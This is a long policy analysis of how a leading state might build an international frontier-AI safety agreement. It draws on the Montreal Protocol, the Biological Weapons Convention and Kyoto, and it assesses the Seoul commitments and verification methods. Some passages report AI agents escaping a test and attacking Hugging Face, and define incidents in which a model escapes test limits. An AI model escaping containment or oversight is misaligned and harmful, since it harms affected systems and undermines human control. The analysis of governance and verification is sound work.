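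If a country that wants to run the talks uses this leverage, the most serious damage may be to its reputation for fairness. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration two weeks before Burnham set out his four safeguards for a global agreement. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson repeated China's opposition to exclusive groupings, according to VOA. Britain can reasonably reply that the text concerns supply chains, but signing it may make Beijing less likely to believe Burnham's claim to be an honest broker.

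Britain might therefore do better to concentrate on the common text and let the EU set conditions on market access. The EU would gain a test method that developers outside Europe had helped to shape, and Britain would gain some of the market power it lacks without having to threaten anyone itself. If the two planned this in secret, other governments would work out what they were doing. Those governments would have less reason to object if Britain published its draft first and the EU then announced that it would accept the resulting tests as evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

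## Recruiting the states and firms whose participation matters

A leader with a published draft has to choose between starting with a few governments that accept demanding terms and adding others later, or inviting everyone and settling for terms they all accept. The AI summits took the second approach, and by the New Delhi summit they had 88 signatories but almost no obligations.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that cooperation goes deeper when the keenest states write the rules and admit others gradually, because reluctant founders weaken the rules for everybody. The world trade system grew roughly this way, from 23 founding countries in 1947 to 166 members now. China negotiated for 15 years to join, largely on terms that existing members had set.

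Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that wide membership conflicts with demanding commitments only if every member must meet the same standard. Nearly every country could join the Paris Agreement because each chose its own target. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made a similar point about AI in November, stressing that states could monitor models in different ways, Libnanews reported. Such variation is reasonable for national inspection systems but would not work for release thresholds, because users everywhere could turn to a model from the country with the loosest threshold.

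### When a club starts to grow by itself

Suppose ten equal states are each deciding whether to join an agreement. A state that joins loses 6 but gains 2 from each other member, for example from that member's test results and incident warnings, while a state that stays out gets nothing.

| Members already in | Gain from joining | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 |
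| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | 12 |

Suppose each of ten states pays 6 to join an agreement and gains 2 for every other member. A state that joins alone loses 6, so nobody wants to be first. With four members, each breaks even. A fifth state then gains 8 for its cost of 6, a sixth gains 10, and once all ten have joined, each is 12 better off. The leader therefore needs to recruit only three states before others join without further persuasion. It could join first and cover the early losses of the next two states, which are 4 and 2. A cheaper option is for each state to sign on condition that three others do.

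The states that matter in AI are far from equal. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China about 15 per cent. Suppose instead that two large states each provide 8 to every other member, and the eight small states each provide 0.5.

If only the eight small states join, each gains 3.5 from the other seven, which is too little to sustain the club. The two large states can form a club by themselves because each gains 8 from the other, and any small state would then gain 16 by joining. With one large state and all eight small ones, the small states benefit, but the large one gains 4 at a cost of 6, so it leaves unless the others pay it to stay. In this example, the small states could cover the shortfall by paying 0.25 each. In reality, they could hardly compensate the United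 States for giving up a commercial or military lead.

### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known agreement that grew from a small group of countries to the whole world. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. The main CFC-producing countries in Europe did not, and growing demand for CFCs in other uses later pushed production up again.

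In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that provided for research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The discovery made the negotiations more urgent, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause when negotiators finished the protocol in 1987.

By then American producers had reasons to want a treaty. An environmental group had sued the government for failing to regulate CFCs further, and members of Congress were proposing new restrictions. In September 1986 the American industry's main lobby group endorsed international limits, as did DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Like the exporters who had to obey the bribery law, these companies wanted foreign competitors to face the same rule. DuPont could also hope to sell substitutes, although historians disagree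 about how much this influenced its position.

The United States first sought an eventual cut of about 95 per cent, while the European Community preferred to cap production. They compromised on a 50 per cent cut by 1999. In September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed the agreement.

The Montreal Protocol would take effect only when at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The United States and the European Community each consumed roughly 30 per cent, so neither was likely to have to cut back while the other did not. Members also had to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Restrictions on products that contained CFCs followed. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) names South Korea as one country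 that these rules helped persuade to join.

The Montreal Protocol let poorer countries delay their CFC cuts by ten years, but China and India still refused to join. They used few CFCs but expected their people to buy millions of refrigerators. In 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching from CFCs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, and governments had strengthened its original requirement from halving CFCs to phasing them out completely.

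### Why it succeeded, and why AI is harder

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions changed countries' incentives. A country outside the treaty would otherwise have enjoyed the protected ozone layer and attracted the factories that members drove away. Under the restrictions, each new member enlarged the market that outsiders lost, until countries lost more by staying out than by joining. The ratification threshold kept early members from being bound alone, and the fund won over countries with little to gain. The threat to restrict trade was credible because doing so would also protect members' own industries.

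Barrett's account is persuasive but hard to prove, because a threat that everyone heeds leaves few cases to study. Cass Sunstein puts more weight on American self-interest in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The US government estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and that the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. On those figures, the cuts were worthwhile for the United States even without a treaty. The two explanations are compatible, since self-interest explains why the United States led and the threat explains why countries with a weaker motive followed.

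No government has a comparable estimate for AI, and the US administration doubts that international limits would benefit the country at all. Unlike DuPont, which could sell a different chemical, a developer that holds back its best model has only an older one to offer. Customs officers can intercept CFCs but can't stop people from copying a model whose weights have been published. AI also matters to countries' military standing, which spray cans did not affect.

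The trade threat would also be aimed at the wrong countries. The protocol's members threatened outsiders smaller than the club, but in AI the hardest states to recruit are the two largest. A club without them would be threatening its own suppliers of chips and models.

The ratification threshold is easier to copy, provided it is based on members' share of computing power instead of the number of signatures. On Epoch's figures, a treaty that took effect once its members had two-thirds of the computing power would need the United States but not China. A threshold of 90 per cent would need both, so neither would have to act without the other, but either could block the treaty by delaying ratification. The fund is worth copying too, since poorer countries asked in Bridgetown for equipment and trained staff.

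### Three groupings of safety institutes

Government testing institutes could begin with the smaller task of agreeing on technical standards. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) compared three groups that might do this. The first is the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, which are the EU and ten countries, all rich democracies or close partners such as Singapore. The second is the United States and China, with or without the others. In the third, institutes advise their national delegations on the ISO/IEC committee on AI, which had 39 voting members in August 2024. Fort rated each group on how fast it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work and how much expertise it had.

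| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries | Low | High | Low | Shared vocabulary and technical interfaces |

These ratings are Fort's judgements, and the first group's high rating for speed now looks generous. The institutes' network, which includes many of the same countries, took 20 months from its founding to publish its first guidance document, which covered only the easier tests. An ISO project can be as quick. The like-minded states have also diverged since 2024, for example in the American and European positions on regulation.

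Fort was more accurate about the second group. Fort thought incident response was a suitable subject for the United States and China because it builds trust without requiring either to reveal much about its models, and the two governments chose it two years later. China also now has a counterpart to the institutes, an association of research bodies formed in early 2025.

Fort recommended using all three groups at once, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. For example, the like-minded states could write a test method and later submit it to ISO and IEC, where China would vote on a text that others had written. If Chinese testers had commented on early drafts, China would have less reason to resist the text at the vote.

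### The coalitions of 2026

In 2026 governments and companies launched or proposed four coalitions on frontier AI, and none of them includes both the United States and China.

| Coalition | Taking part | Absent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya | United States, China, Britain, France | Mandatory tests before release; common standards; perhaps a UN institution |
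| Paris Call, November | At least six governments; firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral | United States, China, Google, Meta | Common evaluation framework; shutdown mechanisms; incident warnings |
| American-led coalition, proposed in June | No members yet | China, by design | Access to models and chips; cooperation on cyber attacks and bioterrorism |
| "Trusted partners", discussed in June | G7 governments | China is not in the G7 | Access to advanced American models |

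President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the September call. They wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to assess a model's risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its support is unusually broad, coming from every inhabited continent except perhaps South America, but few of its supporters govern a country with a frontier developer, which puts them in the same position as the eight small states.

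Macron's Paris Call recruited companies as well as governments. Governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promised to maintain ways of shutting down their models "including during training and internal use" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), a stage that the Council of Europe's convention largely does not cover. Other promises are much looser. Developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and each company can decide when that is. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

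It is not clear who signed the Paris Call on the first day. Canada's government named six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The Dutch government listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. Those nine states are France and the eight countries whose leaders joined Macron's meeting, so either the three added states signed soon afterwards or someone counted participants as signatories. By 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, dpa-AFX reported. A call that doubles or triples its government signatories in two weeks is attracting interest, but joining requires very little of signatories, so this is not yet the kind of tipping that made the Montreal Protocol work.

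The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The United States was willing to listen, though it did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative. This absence is strange because the EU has the only law that could make much of the text compulsory.

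The heads of the AI companies had suggested a different coalition in June, at a private lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead it and China to stay outside. Altman called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", which would be hard to achieve without China. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026)). Apart from OpenAI's account of Altman's remarks, most of this comes from anonymous sources. The companies had a commercial interest in a plan that would secure their access to allied markets and exclude Chinese rivals.

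The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at the same summit would offer a valuable benefit that a club can deny to outsiders, which the September and Paris calls do not. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders were still working out the scheme when the summit ended. If the United States required partners to adopt a common test method in return for access, smaller states would have a strong reason to join. But Washington had cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models days before the summit, so its partners might doubt that the access would last. China would also have no reason to join such a club, and would have a further reason to build its own.

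Companies can partly make up for governments that stay out. OpenAI and Anthropic can follow the Paris Call without the US president's signature, unless he forbids it. No Chinese developer appears on the published lists, but Chinese companies have made comparable promises. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and in December of that year, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. A leader could compare those commitments with the Paris text to see how much the two groups of companies already have in common, without needing a decision from either government.

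### What Washington and Beijing say they have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, all before the G20 summit. Their governments describe the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November; a channel for incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; a channel for incidents |
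| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | More cooperation on AI; both should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Both governments announced the incident channel in September (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House presented the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). According to the newspaper, the "next exchange" probably meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the promise did not necessarily include talks between technical experts. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports China's name for the dialogue. Chinese officials also called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US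 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

Bessent went further in a speech reported on 11 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing test practices would be the most important step so far towards a common standard, but it was an American expectation and not a joint commitment.

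After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua reported that Xi had called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also favoured cooperation, but it did not describe a specific safety mechanism. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

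The next day Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions in a television interview, saying AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement issued after the talks contains this agreement. The agreement is plausible, because Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and Xi's remarks about human control are consistent with it. But until Beijing confirms the wording, other governments should treat it as Bessent's description of a conversation. They should be even more cautious about BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report of a broader agreement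 that neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview supports.

The rivalry limits how far these talks can go. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Xi, by contrast, had called in July for shared rules and technical standards. So the two presidents may be willing to warn each other about accidents while disagreeing about whether anyone else should help set the rules.

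### Whether a third party can lead the two

Britain has helped to bring two rivals together before. In March 1963 its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, urged President Kennedy to try again for a ban on nuclear tests, and the two men proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sending envoys to Moscow. That July, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

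Macmillan was persistent and timed his efforts well, but the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had probably done more to change the other two leaders' minds. Britain was also a nuclear power and had its own tests to give up. Its position in AI is weaker, because London's leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, helped start the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began campaigning for such a treaty at the United Nations in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on the subject. Ireland had made the idea respectable, but serious progress had to wait until the United States and the Soviet Union decided to act. They presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other states then pressed for changes, including a stronger commitment to disarmament.

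When both powers already want something, a third party in AI can probably do as much as Aiken or Macmillan did. Washington and Beijing both want incident warnings, because they need to know whether an AI system that attacks a power grid has escaped from a laboratory or is acting on orders. Their channel will not be much use until they share a definition of an incident. Britain could offer them one, perhaps with Singapore, which hosted the meeting of researchers from both countries in May and whose prime minister signed the September call. If both governments used the definition, other states could adopt it for their own reports, and Britain could include it in the Manchester Compact.

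Release thresholds are different, because neither the United States nor China has shown that it would accept an outsider's limits on its companies. Burnham could still ask Trump and Xi, who expect to meet again at the Miami summit, to let a few other countries observe their exchange on testing. If they refused, Britain would lose little, and it could then ask each of them separately to comment on AISI's draft before other governments sign it.

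## Checking compliance and judging whether the leadership worked

If governments sign the Manchester Compact in November 2027, whether they keep it will depend partly on wording they settled months earlier. Burnham's second safeguard, under which developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, is still too general for anyone to show that a developer had broken it. The table gives examples of what negotiators would have to add.

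| What the text needs | Example for incident reports |
|---|---|
| A precise duty | A developer reports any case in which a model escapes the limits of a test and reaches someone else's computers |
| A deadline | A first notice within 24 hours and a full account within 30 days |
| Reporting | Each government passes notices to the others within two days and publishes a yearly count |
| Verification | Outside evaluators compare the reports with the developer's own logs |
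| A lasting body | A small secretariat with its own budget names governments that report late |
| A way to revise | Members can change the definition of an incident by a two-thirds vote |

Negotiators tend to neglect the last two rows because nobody needs them when the agreement is signed. The Montreal Protocol handles revision well. If its members cannot reach consensus, they can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, with a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change then binds all members without new ratification. The lasting body can be modest. OECD staff already collect companies' answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, and they could take on the incident reports without creating a new institution for Washington to oppose.

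### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks without waiting for other countries to do the same. This was a small sacrifice, since a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. Britain had already proposed a treaty that would have let the United Nations investigate complaints that a country had used such weapons. The Soviet Union dropped its objections to a separate biological treaty in 1971, and that August the two superpowers presented identical drafts. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

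The final text did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an inquiry. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people on a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when scientists defected, starting in 1989.

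*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the Biological Weapons Convention with four other security agreements and concludes that the lack of verification undermined the convention. Members began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets.

The United States had given up its weapons before asking for anything in return. If it had held out for inspectors, there would probably have been no convention, because Soviet leaders of that period refused to let foreigners inspect their military sites. But it could have pressed for two smaller things, a process for investigating suspicions with no single-country veto and a fixed date for reopening the question of inspections. By 1987 Soviet leaders were ready to accept American inspectors at their missile sites.

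Compliance with AI standards is hard to check for a reason that also affects the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that harmless and dangerous facilities can look alike. Vaccine plants and weapons plants use similar fermenters, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether the model it trains is harmless or dangerous. Nuclear missiles are easier to count. Under the first START treaty, as Wasil and colleagues describe, American and Russian inspectors kept a round-the-clock watch at the gates of certain factories. Russia stopped inspections under a later treaty in 2022, which shows that verification depends on continuing consent. But the United States knew at once that inspections had stopped, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat operated for some 15 years before a defector described it.

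### A climate treaty without its main designer

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 had the opposite weakness, because it lost its leader, the United States, after the negotiations. American negotiators had won much of what they wanted, including trade in emission permits and targets averaged over five years. In return they accepted a 7 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels. But in July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones, as Kyoto did. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

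The US withdrawal nearly prevented the treaty from taking effect. It needed ratification by countries that had produced 55 per cent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent and Russia about 17, so without both, the remaining countries could reach only about 47 per cent. Russia could therefore demand concessions. The EU backed its application to join the World Trade Organization, and negotiators had already let Russia, Japan and Canada count more of the carbon their forests absorbed towards their targets. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after it was agreed in Kyoto.

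A leader can do three things beforehand to avoid this. It can get its own legislature's approval, or choose a type of agreement that does not need it, as Obama's negotiators later did in Paris. It can recruit a second sponsor able to carry on alone, a role the EU filled here by default. It can also set a ratification threshold that the treaty could still reach if the leader left. An AI treaty with the two-thirds computing threshold described earlier could never take effect without the United States, so drafters could apply that threshold only to the limits on models and let the duties to report incidents start much sooner.

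### Four questions for judging a leader

Leaders tend to claim credit for whatever follows a signing ceremony. Four questions help to test the claim:

1. Did the final text keep what the leader proposed?
2. Did conduct change by more than the earlier trend would predict?
3. Would it have changed anyway?
4. Did the change last when the leader lost interest?

Comparing the leader's drafts with the final text shows how much of the leader's wording was adopted, but it can overstate the influence of a leader that proposed only what others already wanted. It can also miss a defeat if the leader softened its proposal before publishing it.

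Before-and-after data show whether conduct changed, provided the analyst compares the later data with a projection of the earlier trend. When Russia ratified Kyoto, its emissions were about a third below their 1990 level because the Soviet economy had collapsed, rather than because of compliance with the treaty. Even a clear break in the trend may be due to another event in the same year.

Comparing signatories with firms that did not sign helps to rule out other events as the cause of a change. Suppose the share of signatories that test their models before release rises from 20 to 60 per cent, while the share of other firms that do so rises from 10 to 35 per cent. The signatories' share might have risen by 25 points without the agreement, so the estimated effect of the agreement is the remaining 15 points. That estimate is too high if the signatories were already planning to test, and too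 low if the other firms copied them.

Countries that join a treaty may already have planned to do what it requires. To account for this in a 2012 study of the Kyoto Protocol, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court as a sign of how readily a country joins treaties in general. They found that Kyoto's targets reduced a country's own emissions by about 7 per cent. But emissions from what its people consumed did not fall, because they imported more goods whose production emitted carbon elsewhere. A study of AI rules could similarly overstate their effect if it counted tests in member countries but missed a developer that had moved its riskiest work abroad.

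Process tracing means following the chain of events in one case through drafts, minutes and interviews. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. For example, the leader cannot have caused a ministry's rule if the ministry wrote it before the leader made a proposal. Other evidence comes close to proof, such as minutes showing that officials decided to adopt a rule because the leader asked for it. The lack of such minutes proves little. The method misses conversations that nobody recorded, and people who took part often overrate their own role.

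The last question can only be answered over time, and the best test is a change of government in the leader's own country. The bribery convention passed this test in 2025. An analyst should still check that the rule places a burden on the parties, because governments seldom abandon promises that require nothing of them.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Enough time has passed to judge the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 companies that promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. In its framework, each company had to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them and state what it would do if it could not. In the extreme, it would "not develop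 or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to explain what part outsiders played in checking all this.

Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. METR found only three detailed policies in its first survey, from August 2024. METR (2025) counted nine more in March 2025, and the total was still 12 in December 2025.

Ten of the 12 policies came from the original 16 signatories. Of the other six signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a policy for AI on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but neither document was a plan for severe risks. Mistral has since signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have given regulators an unpublished framework.

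Days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. Its highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) lists six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as non-compliant, but it took these numbers from The Midas Project's tracker, so it does not independently confirm them.

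### How reviewers graded the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four reviewers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion and took a weighted average. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18.

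The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every point would have scored only 54. But the reviewers also found vague wording at the points that matter most, such as promises that a company "may consider" pausing. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The study graded written promises, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. The reviewers disclosed that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

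Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies' research, testing and conduct up to early June 2026, not just their documents. Seven outside experts gave Anthropic a C-plus and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. Three companies failed, including Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models so that customers can adapt and secure them. SaferAI ranked some companies differently, putting Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's wording was firmer, but both reviews found that even the best companies fall well short.

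### Scoring the leadership behind the commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, but Britain had done most of the earlier work, so this tests British leadership. Publishing a framework and holding back a dangerous model are very different duties and need separate scores. A clear yes scores 2, a partial yes 1, and a no or a lack of evidence 0. The scale is reversed for the question of whether conduct would have changed anyway, so a high score there means it probably would not have.

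The Seoul text kept the thresholds and the protection against model theft from Britain's 2023 paper on emerging processes, so publishing gets 2 for wording. The promise to hold a model back gets 1, because companies kept the right to revise it. Britain also borrowed from others, since a list of good practices in the Seoul text repeats almost word for word what leading developers promised the White House in July 2023.

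On conduct, companies had published three policies in the eight months before Seoul. At that pace, the total would have reached about six by the deadline, but METR counted 12 a month after it. That is a clear change, so publishing policies scores 2. The evidence on holding models back is weaker. In December 2025, METR counted nine policies that stated when the company would stop a release and eight that stated when it would stop development. Meta delayed its Muse model in 2026 over safety concerns, but no public evidence shows that the reason was a threshold set because of Seoul, so holding models back scores 1.

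Timing suggests that the Seoul commitments caused much of the publishing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline and before the EU or California had made them compulsory. But those laws would have forced the largest developers to write one within a year or so. Signing also made no visible difference among Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and have no published framework, but neither does Zhipu (now Z.ai), which did sign. Publishing scores 1 here and holding back scores 0.

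Britain turned to other matters soon after the deadline, and the Paris summit barely addressed the subject. The frameworks have lasted anyway. Several companies have since updated theirs, and California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for developers that violate their own frameworks. Publishing therefore scores 2 for lasting. Holding back scores 0 because the Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

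| Question | Publishing a framework | Holding back a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the text keep the proposal? | 2 | 1 |
| Did conduct change beyond the trend? | 2 | 1 |
| Was the change unlikely to happen anyway? | 1 | 0 |
| Did it last? | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 8 | 7 | 2 |

A stricter judge could take a point off the score for publishing because six companies never complied, but the gap would still be wide. British leadership got companies to write things down, though there is very little evidence that it changed which models they built or released.

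Governments did worse than companies. Their ministers promised in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, but governments produced none. The summits continue, and Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that they have grown in scale and participation. This shows that a forum can continue after its founder loses interest, even if governments don't keep the promises they made there.

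### Whether the companies broke their word

The six original signatories without a framework breached the commitments by missing a clear deadline. It is harder to judge whether a revision is a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they explain the change publicly. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop a dangerous model, so companies can apparently revise even that. Anthropic published its new policy in February 2026 together with its reasons, so it kept to the letter of the commitments while giving up what most people would have thought was their main point.

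Some other revisions look more like breaches. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly saying why. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version of the framework. It also released Grok 4 without the capabilities report that usually accompanies a new model, although it had promised to share its test results. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds of some kind.

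The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, does not prove that OpenAI breached the Seoul commitments. Companies had promised to assess and limit risks, and a company that does both can still have an accident. OpenAI would be in breach if the agents had crossed one of its thresholds and it had not applied the safeguards its framework requires at that level. At the highest level, those safeguards must be in place even during development. Settling the question would take test results and logs from before the attack, which nobody has a right to see under the Seoul text.

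Drafters of the Manchester Compact could avoid both problems with little effort. They could list the promises that a company may not weaken without giving governments 90 days' notice, and give a named evaluator access to the logs after any serious incident.

### What a verifier could check today

Testing by outside evaluators is the most direct way to check compliance with an AI standard, but the evaluators need access to the models. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI has since tested many models, still with the developers' permission. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported that participants at the AI meetings of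 mid-2026 generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

Even with full access, evaluators are limited by the tests they use. AISI has said that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the results. Evaluators can still check compliance with a standard by establishing whether a company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results, even if the standard turns out to be too weak.

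Incident reports are cheaper, but developers can leave incidents out, so reports from victims provide a check. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, victims report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported two-thirds of the incidents that victims reported. If they report the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 60, of which ten are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if developers and victims mostly notice the same dramatic cases.

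Records of computing use are harder to fake. At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a training run would keep 10,000 modern chips busy for about a month, if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The data centre's operator and its electricity supplier would both have records of that. The records show how much computing a customer bought, but not what the model can do. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so over time more models with that capability fall below a fixed threshold.

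The three methods work better together. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a breach, at least one would catch it about 66 per cent of the time. A penalty of about 1.5 would then be enough to deter a breach in the prisoners' dilemma described earlier, compared with about 3.3 for a single method. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because evaluators and regulators both rely on the developer's logs.

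### The dispute over binding treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Auditors would examine each model, its security and the company's management, and a network of government institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The case for a treaty over national laws is that the chip supply chain is global, harm crosses borders and countries competing with one another will neglect safety.

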